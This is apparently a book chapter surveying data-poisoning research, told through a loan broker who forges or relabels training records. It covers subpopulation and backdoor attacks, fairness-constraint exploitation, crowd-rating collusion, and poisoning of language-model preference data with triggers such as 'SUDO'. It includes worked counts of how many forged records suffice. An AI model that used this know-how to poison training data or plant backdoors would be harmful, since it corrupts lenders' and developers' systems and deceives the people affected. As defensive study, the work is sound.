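Private benefit is the hardest to judge, because most choices benefit somebody. Hospitals may save money by using the cost label, but saving money is one of the care programme's known aims. A payment from someone who expects to gain from the result is more suspicious, especially if the decision-maker would otherwise have chosen differently. The opioid maker estimated its return before it paid, and it used its marketing budgets to pay.

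In the loan example, the broker might propose the six-month target at a meeting, disclose the commission, and persuade the credit managers with the argument about fresher data. The change would then be a policy decision, even if the lender later lost money. It would be corrupt if the broker paid a data scientist to present it as a technical improvement.

The law on display bias can change over time. American Airlines owned SABRE and wanted to sell its own seats, so the complaint against display bias was largely about competition and whether agents could trust the list of flights. According to the Federal Register (2004), the US Department of Transportation decided to keep its ban on display bias for only six months while it prepared to deregulate reservation systems completely. It retained the power to act against anti-competitive practices by airlines or reservation systems.

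## Inserting or altering training records

Only someone with influence over a model's design can change its target, but other interested parties may be able to change the records it is trained on. The broker, for example, would do this by adding 34 forged records of fully repaid loans to the lender's archive.

### How many records it takes

The broker can calculate in advance that 34 repaid loans are needed. If a group has *d* defaults among *n* loans, adding *m* repaid loans lowers its default rate from *d*/*n* to *d*/(*n* + *m*). The new rate is below a threshold *t* when *m* exceeds *d*/*t* − *n*. With 10 defaults, 50 loans and a threshold of 0.12, *m* has to exceed 33.3, and adding 34 loans lowers the rate to 10/84, or 11.9%.

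The forged loans make up 0.34% of the archive. They lower the overall default rate from 8% (800 in 10,000) to 7.97% (800 in 10,034), a change that nobody is likely to question. The formula does not depend on the size of the archive, so the same 34 records would mislead a lender with a million past loans about this group just as easily, even though they would be only 0.0034% of its data.

Someone who can edit or remove existing records needs to change fewer of them. Deleting five of the group's ten defaults leaves 5 in 45, or 11.1%. Altering the entry that puts those five borrowers in the group, such as an occupation code, has the same effect on the score. The five defaults then stay in the archive but in another group, so the number of loans and the overall default rate do not change. A check of the archive's totals could reveal the deletions or the forgeries, but not the altered entries.

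Most researchers assume that the attacker can only add records, because this doesn't require the ability to change existing ones. Adding records is still difficult in lending, where the training records cover loans that the lender itself made. A broker would need either a clerk's help or a lender that supplements its own records with loan histories from an outside supplier.

### One optimisation inside another

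Few real models keep a separate average for each group, so an attacker can't usually read the answer off a simple formula. Researchers describe the general problem as a two-level optimisation. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write it in essentially this form:

choose *D*ₚ to maximise *W*(*D*′, *θ*\*), where *θ*\* is the *θ* that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *D*ₚ, *θ*).

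*D* is the set of *n* genuine training records, *D*ₚ is the set of records that the attacker adds, and ∪ combines the two sets. *θ* is the model's parameters, and *L* is the loss, the total penalty for wrong estimates on the training records. In the second half of the formula, the lender, unaware of the tampering, trains on the combined records and obtains *θ*\*, the parameters with the smallest loss.

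The first half describes the attacker's choice. *D*′ is a set of untouched cases that matter to the attacker, and *W* measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's purpose on them. The attacker can add at most *εn* records, where *ε* is the poisoning budget as a fraction of the genuine data. Some papers instead divide by the whole training set, including the false records, so a poisoning rate of 20% in those papers corresponds to an *ε* of 0.25.

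In the loan example, *D* holds the 10,000 past loans and *D*ₚ the 34 forged ones. *θ* is a list of estimated default rates, one for each group. *D*′ holds the broker's future clients, and *W* is the share of those clients who score below 12%.

The lender's half of the problem is easy here, because the best estimate for the group is always its default rate. In a realistic model, each false record shifts parameters used to score all applicants, and the attacker has to retrain a copy of the model to see the result. A common method starts with some plausible false records and calculates which small change to them would increase *W* fastest. It then makes that change, retrains the copy, and repeats until *W* stops rising. Large neural networks take too much computation to retrain fully at every step. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of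 the field, describes methods that simulate only a few steps of training, and treats most other poisoning techniques as shortcuts for solving the same two-level problem.

The main kinds of data poisoning differ in which cases the attacker includes in *D*′. In an availability attack, *D*′ contains every case the model will ever score, and in targeted poisoning, it contains one case or a few. In subpopulation poisoning, it contains a whole group of similar cases, and in a backdoor attack, any case that contains the trigger. In all of these except the availability attack, the attacker also wants decisions about all other cases to stay the same.

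### Availability attacks

The earliest poisoning research was about attacks that make systems useless. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker in the 2008 spam filter attack sent spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate email.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes a way to calculate a damaging false training record. A support vector machine, a standard method at the time, separates two classes of records with a boundary whose position depends on the few records closest to it. One well-placed false record can therefore move the boundary a long way. The attack adds a record with a chosen label and adjusts its other values step by step in the direction that most increases errors on a separate set of cases.

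The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that a single added record could do considerable damage, and that the error rate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, rose to between 15% and 20%. But the attacker needed full knowledge of the learning method and its training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), by the group that developed the attack, notes that such attacks can also affect systems that retrain on data collected during use, as a lender's model does.

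In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues tested attacks on data closer to the records that decision algorithms use. They attacked linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, on three public datasets. One listed 5,700 patients and the doses of the blood thinner warfarin they needed. Another listed loans from the platform Lending Club, where the model predicted the interest rate, and the third listed the sale prices of 1,460 houses. They used 1,400 records from each dataset and poisoned between 4% and 20% of the training data.

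In the worst case, the model's mean squared error rose to 155.7 times its original value. In one type of regression used to predict warfarin doses, 20% poison changed the predicted dose by 139% for half of the patients and by up to 359% for a tenth of them. With 8% poison, the change for half of the patients was still 75%.

The loan data was more resistant. At a 20% poisoning rate, the best attack on house prices produced an error of 0.369, compared with 0.054 for an older method. On loans, the errors were 0.038 and 0.027. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the loan records did not fit a straight-line model well, so false records could not differ as much from the genuine ones. Real credit data is often messy, which may give lenders some accidental protection against this kind of attack.

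In one test on loans, a quick statistical method that used only limited knowledge of the training process did 11% more damage than the full optimisation. It took about a hundredth of a second on the loan data, while the full optimisation took 160 seconds.

Still, few interested parties apart from competitors would choose an availability attack, since a broker gains nothing if the model scores clients at random.

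### Targeted and clean-label attacks

Targeted poisoning changes the decision on a chosen case, such as one large loan application. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by inserting several records that resemble the target and carry the desired label, as Vassilev and colleagues explain. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the harder clean-label version, in which someone else assigns the labels honestly.

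Shafahi and colleagues showed in 2018 how this can work with images. Before a neural network decides what a picture shows, it converts the picture into a list of numbers called features. Their attack takes an ordinary picture from the class that the attacker wants and changes it slightly. As Goldblum and colleagues describe it, the poisoned picture *x*ₚ is the *x* that minimises

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ₜ)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *x*₀‖².

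Here *x*ₜ is the target picture, *x*₀ is the ordinary picture, *f* converts a picture to features, and ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. The left-hand term brings the poisoned picture's features close to the target's. The right-hand term keeps the poisoned picture looking like the ordinary one to a person, and *β* sets the balance between them. An honest annotator labels the poisoned picture correctly, but a network trained on it learns to assign features like the target's to the wrong class.

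This method suits attacks on victims who download a pretrained network and retrain only its last step, because the attacker can get the same *f*. Goldblum and colleagues cite tests in which the method often failed when the attacker did not know the victim's network and training settings.

Geiping and colleagues removed some of this dependence with an attack called Witches' Brew. During training, each record pushes the network's parameters in a particular direction. Witches' Brew adjusts the poisoned pictures until their push matches the one that would make the network misclassify the target. According to Goldblum and colleagues, it was the first targeted attack on a network trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large image collection, and it also worked against a commercial Google service.

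In lending, a clean-label attack would mean bringing in real borrowers who go on to repay and whose forms resemble a future client's in the features the model weighs most. That is much harder than altering a picture, because an occupation or a postcode can't be changed slightly, as the colour of a pixel can. Nearly all the clean-label targeted attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list worked only on images, and the exception needed control of a large share of the training set.

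Changing a single decision also takes many poisoned records. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) puts the number at around 50 for a neural network trained from scratch. The broker's 34 forged loans help every future client in the group, although the models are too different for a strict comparison. Someone who cares about a single application would usually find it easier to falsify that application.

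### Subpopulation attacks

The broker's forgery is an example of subpopulation poisoning, which Jagielski and colleagues introduced as a compromise between availability and targeted attacks. The attacker picks a group with a filter, a rule that returns 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. A successful attack has high *target damage*, the rise in the model's error rate among members, and low *collateral damage*, the rise among everyone else. It must also work on members the attacker didn't know about at the time, just as the broker wants next year's clients to pass.

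The assumed attacker is fairly weak. It cannot see the training data or the model's parameters, and it can only add records, but it has a separate set of similar data, such as a public dataset. In the basic method, the attacker takes realistic records from the group, gives them the wrong label, and adds them to the training set.

One of their experiments used the UCI Adult dataset, which has 48,843 rows of census-style data for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers grouped the records by education, race and gender, kept groups with 10 to 100 records, and trained a small neural network that was 83.7% accurate without poisoned data. When they added as many false records as a group had genuine ones, the error rate of the worst-hit group rose by 46.7 percentage points. Across the ten worst-hit groups, it rose by 14.8 points.

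Doubling the amount of poisoned data did not make the worst case worse, as the largest rise was then only 25 points, perhaps because a few test cases can swing the result in such small groups. Results for the worst-hit groups also overstate what an attacker interested in one particular group can expect, since that attacker cannot choose the most vulnerable group. On the same scale, the broker's 34 poisoned loans to 50 genuine ones give a poisoning rate of 0.68.

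The effects on images were larger. Adding 126 pictures to a training set of 25,000 (about 0.5%) produced a 74% error rate in one group, while accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same. In a face dataset with 7,000 training pictures, 29 false ones (about 0.4%) raised the error rate of one group by 50%.

An attack's success depends partly on the group it targets. If the members' forms look much like other people's, a model that learns to approve them will also approve outsiders, which could expose the attack. The model's decisions may be easier to change for a group on which its predictions are already uncertain. For attackers who don't mind which group they target, Jagielski and colleagues automatically sorted records into clusters and looked for the most vulnerable ones. The broker has less choice, because only some clients bring a commission.

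These experiments add records, while *Fragile Giants* (2024) defines a version of the attack that transforms records already in the dataset. An insider with editing rights would probably prefer this version because it takes less work, just as altering five defaults is easier than forging 34 repayments.

### Backdoors

In 2017, Gu and colleagues published BadNets, which is generally regarded as the first backdoor attack on modern neural networks. They added a small patch to some of the training pictures and relabeled those pictures as a class of their choice. The network learned to assign any picture with the patch to that class. It classified ordinary pictures normally, so they did not reveal the backdoor.

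Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018), in *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, used a single pixel as the trigger and left the labels unchanged. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, they set the blue value of one pixel to zero in every training picture of an aeroplane. They then made the same change to test pictures from another class. Four of the six networks they trained misclassified between 74.1% and 98.9% of these pictures. A fifth, which was much deeper, made about 24 times as many mistakes on them as it did without tampering. The sixth was more resistant.

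In the network whose training was plotted, accuracy on the training and validation pictures looked the same with and without tampering. The validation pictures also contained the altered pixel, so checking against them could not expose the tampering.

However, Alberti and colleagues had to alter an entire class, about a tenth of the data. They also designed the attack to make the network fail on unaltered aeroplanes, a side effect they acknowledge a real attacker would not want. Jagielski and colleagues likewise say that backdoor attacks need a relatively large share of the training data, such as 10% or 20%.

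The requirement could be much smaller in a simple loan model. Suppose the broker invents five repaid loans that share a combination of entries no genuine borrower has used. The lookup model treats these five loans as a separate group and, because none defaulted, scores it 0%. Any later client who enters the same combination passes. A careful lender would refuse to estimate a rate from five loans, and a realistic model would also weigh the other entries, so five is close to the minimum.

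The evidence for backdoors is strongest for images, but Vassilev and colleagues also describe clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. The models included random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees and are common in credit scoring.

### What overall accuracy misses

Subpopulation poisoning suits an interested party with a whole class of clients. The clients don't have to do anything unusual or even know about the scheme, so they can answer questions honestly. A backdoor requires someone to put the trigger into each application, which creates more witnesses and a pattern that an investigator could find. But a backdoor also lets a broker sell access client by client, and an auditor who checks the group's average score will see nothing odd.

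In either case, the lender's accuracy figures may look fine, and the forged loans could even improve them. Suppose the lender counts a decision as correct if it refuses a borrower who would default or accepts one who would repay. The honest model refuses everyone in the small group, so it is correct on 10 of the 50 genuine loans, while the poisoned model accepts everyone and is correct on 40. Accuracy across the archive of 10,000 loans therefore rises by 0.3 percentage points.

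The lender still loses money, because a default costs far more than a repaid loan earns. If 12% is the lender's break-even point, each default cancels the profit on 88/12, or about 7.3, repaid loans. The group's ten defaults therefore cancel the profit on about 73.3 repaid loans, but the group has only 40. The broker has to forge the missing 33.3, rounded up to 34, to make the group appear to break even.

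Mean squared error, which is computed from the scores themselves, would rise by only about 0.00003 on the genuine loans. A breakdown by group would be much more informative, provided the lender thinks to check this particular group and has clean records to check it against. If the lender tests the model on the poisoned archive, the group's default rate is 11.9%, exactly as the model predicts.

### Attacks that worsen the treatment of a group

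In the examples so far, poisoning has helped a group, but it can also harm one, and somebody may profit from that harm. For example, a lender that charges very high interest gains customers whenever a bank's model turns more people away.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed poisoned training data to widen the gap in outcomes between two groups without reducing accuracy much. They measured the gap by dividing the share of the disadvantaged group that gets the good outcome by the share of the advantaged group that does. If a lender approves 63% of the disadvantaged group and 90% of the advantaged group, the ratio is 0.7. Under a US rule of thumb for employment, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

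Researchers tested the attack on the COMPAS dataset, which covers 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, and records whether police rearrested each of them within two years. The poisoned models wrongly predicted rearrest for more people in the disadvantaged group and wrongly predicted no rearrest for more people in the advantaged one. The attack had a smaller effect on accuracy. An ordinary availability attack changed the gap between the groups far less, so an attacker who wants unfair treatment has to design the attack for that purpose.

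Attackers who had only similar data and no access to the real model could still widen the gap. But above about 20% poison, their results became erratic and accuracy fell sharply, which would make the attack easy to notice. Poison designed for one kind of model also worked against several others, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

### How a fairness constraint can help an attacker

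Some organisations train models under a fairness constraint, a rule that limits how differently the model may treat two groups. One common rule, *equalised odds*, requires equal error rates in both groups among people with the same true outcome. A lending model, for example, should make mistakes equally often in both groups among borrowers who repay, and also among borrowers who default. In practice, the training program must keep the difference in error rates between the groups at or below a limit, *δ*, for both sets of borrowers.

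A rule requiring equal error rates across groups gives extra weight to records from small groups, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose a minority accounts for 40 of the 800 defaults in the training data and the majority for the other 760. The model wrongly accepts a tenth of the defaulters in each group, so the rule is satisfied. An attacker then adds 40 minority borrowers who defaulted even though their applications looked excellent. The model accepts them all, and its error rate among minority defaulters rises from 4 in 40 (10%) to 44 in 80 (55%).

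Without the constraint, the training program could allow 40 extra mistakes. Under the constraint, it has to close the gap, either by refusing excellent-looking minority applicants, most of whom would have repaid, or by accepting more defaulters from the majority. In the worst case, matching the 55% rate takes 342 additional mistakes among the majority. The 40 added records are 0.4% of the archive, and all of them may be accurate.

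Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, tested this on COMPAS data, with race as the protected characteristic. In their weaker attack, the attacker can choose which real records to add but cannot change any entry or label. An insider who decides which past cases go into the archive can do the same. The most effective poisoning records came mostly from the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the rarer outcome.

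The table shows the fairness gap (the larger difference in error rates) on clean test data. The attacker added one record for every ten genuine ones.

| Training data | No constraint | *δ* = 0.1 | *δ* = 0.01 | *δ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Poison chosen only to reduce accuracy | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Poison chosen to exploit the constraint | not applicable | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

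The constraints worked on clean data, but when the data included poison designed to exploit them, the strictest constraint produced the largest gap, more than twice that of a model with no constraint. The poison also reduced accuracy. When the attacker added one record for every five genuine ones, the constrained models did little better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Most of this loss in accuracy affected the majority, whereas in the unconstrained model it mostly affected the minority.

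As the amount of poison grew, the constrained models also got more of the poisoned records right and fewer of the genuine ones. The unconstrained model got almost none of the poisoned records right at any level. This fits the explanation that the constraint forces the training program to accommodate records it would otherwise leave as errors.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for an ordinary lender. Chang and colleagues removed the hardest cases from the clean and test data, because models trained on the full dataset did barely better than always guessing the same outcome, and then let the attacker use those cases. The attacker also knew the clean data and the constraint, and could poison up to one record in eleven, which is a large share.

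Later results were less uniform. Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, also attacked constrained models on COMPAS, and found that choosing real records in this way reliably reduced accuracy but did not always widen the gap. With *δ* at 0.1, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, while the gap narrowed from 0.103 to 0.069. The gap widened only under stricter constraints. An attacker who could alter the entries and sought only to increase unfairness nearly doubled the gap to 0.200, while accuracy fell only to 90.6%.

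A lender could easily miss such an attack if it checks fairness on its training records. The training program enforces the limit *δ* on those records, including the poisoned ones, so a model trained with *δ* = 0.01 can have a gap of one percentage point on them and 37 points among new applicants.

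## Corrupting labels, ratings and user feedback

The broker's 34 forged loans brought the small group's score just below the lender's 12% threshold. A clerk in the collections department can instead lower the score to 10% by relabelling five of the group's ten defaults as repaid, without adding records or changing the application forms. Researchers call this label flipping.

### Why one label outweighs several new records

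To pass, a group of *n* loans must have fewer than *tn* defaults, where *t* is the threshold. With 50 loans and a threshold of 12%, the group must have fewer than six, but it has ten. Each flipped label removes one default, so four flips bring the group exactly to the threshold and a fifth takes it below. Adding an invented repaid loan only makes the group larger, which raises *tn* by 0.12. Closing the gap of four this way takes more than 4/0.12, or 33.3, invented loans. One flip therefore closes as much of the gap as 1/*t* insertions, which is about 8.3 at this threshold and 20 at a threshold of 5%.

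The advantage almost disappears when the aim is to harm a group. Suppose a competitor wants the lender to turn away a group that has 4 defaults in 50 loans, a score of 8%. Relabelling two repaid loans as defaults raises the score to 12%, and the lender refuses everyone in the group. Three invented defaults would do the same (7 in 53, or 13.2%). Because defaults are rare, an invented default changes the score much more than an invented repayment does.

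Flipped labels can also be easier to explain away. If the clerk types "repaid", anyone who compares the labels with the payment ledger will find the lie. But collections staff have some say over when a late loan counts as a default. The clerk could grant five borrowers a generous extension just before the 24 months run out, and the ledger would then match the labels.

### Annotators and the crowd

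Many labels are matters of opinion that no record can confirm, such as whether a review is favourable or a message is abusive. Companies often crowdsource these labels by paying large numbers of people online to give their opinions. Because individual workers make mistakes, companies usually give each item to several of them and combine the answers.

The simplest way to combine several workers' labels is a majority vote. If the company assigns three workers to each item at random, colluders who make up a tenth of the workforce hold a majority on only 2.8% of items, and those who make up a fifth hold one on 10.4%. But if colluders can choose their own tasks, they need only two people on an item to control its label. If the two honest workers disagree on a borderline item, one colluder is enough.

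More elaborate methods give extra weight to reliable workers. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe a widely used one for numerical ratings. It starts with equal weights and takes the average rating for each item. It then measures how far each worker's ratings lie from those averages, using squared distances summed over all the items that worker rated, and sets the worker's weight to

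*w* = log(total distance of all workers ÷ distance of this worker).

The program recalculates the averages with the new weights, then the weights with the new averages, and repeats until the numbers barely change. A worker who usually agrees with everyone else ends up with more influence.

The weakness is that a worker can gain influence on some items and use it on others. Suppose six people rate 100 loan applications for risk on a scale from 0 to 100. Four are honest, and their ratings are typically 10 points away from the combined score. The other two collude and stay within 2 points of it on 99 applications. The last application comes from a friend's business, and the honest raters give it 70 while the colluders give it 10. A plain average would be 50, but the weighting formula, which is meant to protect against careless workers, gives each colluder about 2.6 times the weight of an honest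 rater, and the score settles at about 36.

Fang and colleagues treat the attack as a two-level optimisation, like the one for inserted records. The attacker chooses ratings that move the combined scores as far as possible, knowing that the company will then compute the weights. In one of their datasets, 38 workers had rated the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100, with ten workers rating each one. When malicious workers made up 10% of the workforce, here four people, the average error rose to 93.69. The paper defines error as squared distance, so if this figure follows that definition, the typical shift was about 10 points.

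This attacker knew how the ratings were combined and, in the stronger version of the attack, every honest worker's ratings. Fang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically know this where the ratings are public, and could otherwise learn some of them by bribing workers or stealing their passwords.

### Police records

Other labels come from officials who record events for their own purposes. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, studied US police forces that had used software to forecast where crimes would happen or who would be involved in them. These forces had used this "predictive policing" software while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise unlawful practices. The paper's term "dirty data" covers records produced by such practices and crime figures that officers deliberately manipulated.

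Both kinds work like flipped labels. An officer who plants drugs on someone adds a crime to the archive that never happened, and a commander who has a robbery recorded as lost property keeps a real one out. The commander may only want better crime figures and may never have heard of the prediction software, but a model trained on the archive would still learn that the area is safe.

Richardson and colleagues describe three places in detail. They found that dirty data had gone directly into Chicago's predictive system, and they judged the risk of this in New Orleans to be extremely high. In Maricopa County, Arizona, too little information was public to assess the risk properly. These findings are good evidence that corrupt records were available to deployed systems and that Chicago's system used them, but they do not show how much any prediction changed as a result. Measuring that would require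 a copy of the system and an honest record of crime from the same years, and these police forces had not kept such a record.

### Preference data for language models

Developers of language models use a different kind of label, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these comparisons train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The probability that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' scores. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

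A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products could benefit from tampering with these comparisons. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of attack in *PoisonBench*. They poisoned 3% of a public preference dataset by rewriting the preferred answers to mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Starbucks, and adding a trigger phrase, "What do you think?", to the questions. They then trained 22 open models on the data and measured how much more often each one used the name when the trigger was present.

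Averaged over four names, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points in one model to 81.9 in another. Without the trigger, nearly all the models behaved almost as if trained on clean data. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the increase was 8 points for the smallest and 78 for one with 14 billion parameters, but the larger of the two Yi-1.5 models was more resistant.

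A model that resists an attack with one trigger may still be vulnerable to the same attack with another. In Llama-3-8b, the attack using Tesla's name raised mentions by only 5.6 points with the original trigger phrase, but by 96.6 points when Fu and colleagues replaced that phrase with the unusual word "SUDO".

Their claim that even a minimal amount of poison can have a large effect is harder to accept, because the formula they base it on gives only a slight effect at low poisoning rates, though the effect grows quickly at higher ones. In this formula, which they fitted to their results, the logarithm of the name's frequency rises linearly with the share of poisoned data. For Tesla and Llama-3-8b, it gives a frequency of about 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 4.5% at 3%.

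A second attack in *PoisonBench* is closer to label flipping. Fu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of another dataset, again adding a trigger to the question. They favoured pairs of similar overall quality, because those swaps are harder to notice. With the trigger present, the models' helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, while their honesty scores never fell by more than 12. A variant of DPO designed to cope with noisy labels gave almost no protection in a related test.

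Both attacks require someone who can edit the questions. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider an annotator who can change only the labels, which they regard as arguably the most realistic case. They ask how few flips would steer a reward model to a chosen result. If the model scores answers using a small number of features, many comparisons shift it in the same direction, so an attacker can replace one set of flips with a smaller set that has the same combined effect. They show how to find a smaller set for any existing label-flipping attack. Their proofs assume the attacker can see the whole dataset and adjust the probability of each label, whereas a real annotator sees a batch of questions and can only choose one answer or the other.

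Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, give a minimum for DPO. They study a simplified model in which each flipped label pushes the training by a fixed amount, however far training has gone. If the attacker wants the model to end up with particular parameters, the honest comparisons will pull it away from them with a total strength *G*. Each flip can cancel at most 2*β* of that pull, where *β* is a setting that controls how strongly each comparison counts. The attacker therefore needs at least

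*G*/(2*β*) flips.

The flips must also point in the right direction, so the true number needed may be higher, or no set of flips may work. Because *G* adds up the pull of every comparison, doubling a dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles the minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues report a similar result from earlier theoretical work, in which the number of inserted comparisons had to grow in proportion to the dataset.

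Annotators also make mistakes and disagree in good faith. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training methods meant to withstand a limited number of flipped labels, whatever the cause.

### Systems that learn from their users

Annotators have a contract with the company, but many systems also learn from anyone who opens an account, and they keep doing so after launch.

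A recommender system, which suggests products, films or songs, typically finds users with similar tastes and recommends to each what the others liked. A seller can exploit this by creating fake accounts that rate popular items much as the intended customers do, then give the seller's product top ratings. The system matches these accounts with real customers and recommends the product to them. Researchers call this a shilling attack. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Data Leverage* that carefully optimised fake ratings can do much more damage than simple ones, such as random or average ratings for many items. A new product should be the easiest to promote because it has few genuine ratings to outweigh the fake ones, just as a group with only 50 loans is easy to skew.

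Real users can also coordinate to influence algorithms. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) studies fans who work together to learn how a platform's algorithms behave and then coordinate their activity to influence them, often getting around the platform's intended rules. Deleting fake accounts would not remove these fans' accounts, because real people use them.

The best-known case of users corrupting a system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline, blaming a coordinated attack. Tay is a weaker example of poisoning than its fame suggests, because some of the worst posts were messages that users had told it to repeat, which it could do without having learned anything.

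Gmail is a clearer case because its spam filter learns from user reports. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made several large-scale attempts to skew the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. This is label flipping by outsiders with a commercial motive. Bursztein's account does not establish that more spam got through.

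The third case involves VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus products and shares them with security companies. MITRE, a US research organisation, lists an incident that researchers at the security company McAfee noticed. Someone had used a tool to rewrite the code of a piece of ransomware into many variants, then uploaded them. Some of the variants no longer worked as programs, but antivirus products still gave them the ransomware's name, so the uploader did not need to alter any labels. A company that trained a detector on those files and names would teach it to identify harmless files as ransomware. MITRE's account does not establish who uploaded the variants or whether any detector got worse.

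### Changing a language model with votes

Chatbots often ask users to mark an answer with a thumbs up or down, and developers may use these votes in later training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how a user can exploit this to promote a false statement, even though users can only judge answers, not write them. The simulated attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up whenever it picks the false one. The developer then receives a false statement that the model wrote and a user marked as good.

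The main tests used 2,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned, and an open model with 7 billion parameters. One false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. Before the attack, the model chose the false claim over the true one in 5% of tests about such inventions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had also included the question later used in the test. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. An attacker who could write the training examples directly raised the rate of false choices to 97%.

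A false financial headline, such as one reporting a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, is more useful to an interested party because a trader who had bet on a fall could profit from it. The model chose such headlines in 34% of tests before the attack and 80.7% afterwards. It still chose them in 73% of tests with only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones.

These percentages come from tests that offered the model the false statement as one of two options. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the invented animals or the financial news, the model mostly went back to its original answers. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, it gave false answers 16% of the time, but half of those examples were poisoned, a larger share of a developer's feedback than any real attacker is likely to supply.

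The attack worked better when it strengthened a tendency the model already had. After training on votes for code that skips a standard security check, the model left out the check in 60% of open programming tasks. A thief or a company selling an insecure product might find this useful.

Most of these results depend on one training method. When Hillel and colleagues switched to DPO, the model chose the false claims in 11% of two-way tests and gave them in 5% of open answers. They call this comparable to their other results, although 11% is far below 51%. They trained only open models on poisoned feedback. With OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5, they tested only the first step, asking it to pick at random, and it produced the false statement about 43% of the time. A developer that filters its feedback could do better or worse than the small models suggest.

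Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, whereas the earlier finding was that flips must keep pace with the dataset. The results probably differ because the attackers have different goals. Yang and colleagues' attacker wants to replace the model's whole pattern of behaviour, and every honest comparison in the data works against that. Hillel and colleagues' attacker wants to change the answer to one question, and the other 10,000 examples contain nothing about it. Similarly, halving the overall default rate in the loan archive takes more flips as the archive grows, but changing the result for the small group always takes five.

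### Collective action by users

Users can also work together, sometimes openly, for a shared purpose. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) study how large a group must be to change what a platform's model learns. In their example, a model on a freelancing website assigns skills to people based on their résumés. Group members add an unusual mark to their résumés and have them labelled with a skill they all want, such as database administration. They hope the model will learn to associate the mark with the skill. This is a backdoor, with the mark as its trigger.

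Success, *S*, is the share of résumés that would receive the desired skill if their authors added the mark. It depends on three quantities:

- *α* is the collective's share of the training data.
- *ξ* is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the mark.
- *Δ* is the largest lead that any other label has over the desired one among those ordinary résumés.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, prove a general bound. For one collective and a model that always picks the most common label for each exact combination of features, it becomes

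*S* ≥ 1 − *ξΔ*(1 − *α*)/*α*.

This is because, for any résumé with the mark, the collective's examples count toward the desired skill with a weight of *α*, and ordinary examples count against it with a weight of at most (1 − *α*)*Δ*. The collective fails only where ordinary résumés outweigh its own. Since ordinary résumés with the mark make up only *ξ* of the total, there can't be many such cases.

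Suppose one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the mark, so *ξ* is 0.0001, and *Δ* is 0.9. To guarantee a 90% success rate, the collective needs about 0.09% of the data, or 23 résumés in 25,000. If one ordinary résumé in 100 already has the mark, the collective needs 8.3%, or more than 2,000. A rare mark requires fewer résumés because hardly any honest examples contradict the collective's. The bound weakens when models fall short of the ideal, as real ones do. Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of their analysis in 2024.

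They tested the idea on almost 30,000 real résumés, using 25,000 to train a small language model to assign each résumé up to ten computing skills. The mark was a little-used dash after every twentieth word. When the collective changed both text and labels, it succeeded reliably with less than 0.5% of the training data (fewer than 125 résumés). When it could change only the text of résumés that already had the desired label, it needed about 10% of them, or between 1% and 5% of all résumés, depending on the skill. Even then, the model listed the skill but did not reliably rank it first.

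Competition and privacy measures both make it harder for collectives to succeed. Battiloro and colleagues' bound on success falls when several collectives use overlapping marks to seek different labels. *Crowding Out The Noise* finds that collectives are weaker under a common privacy technique that caps the influence of each training record and adds random noise. Because members may run risks by changing their data, *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) develops ways to estimate the effect before anyone acts.

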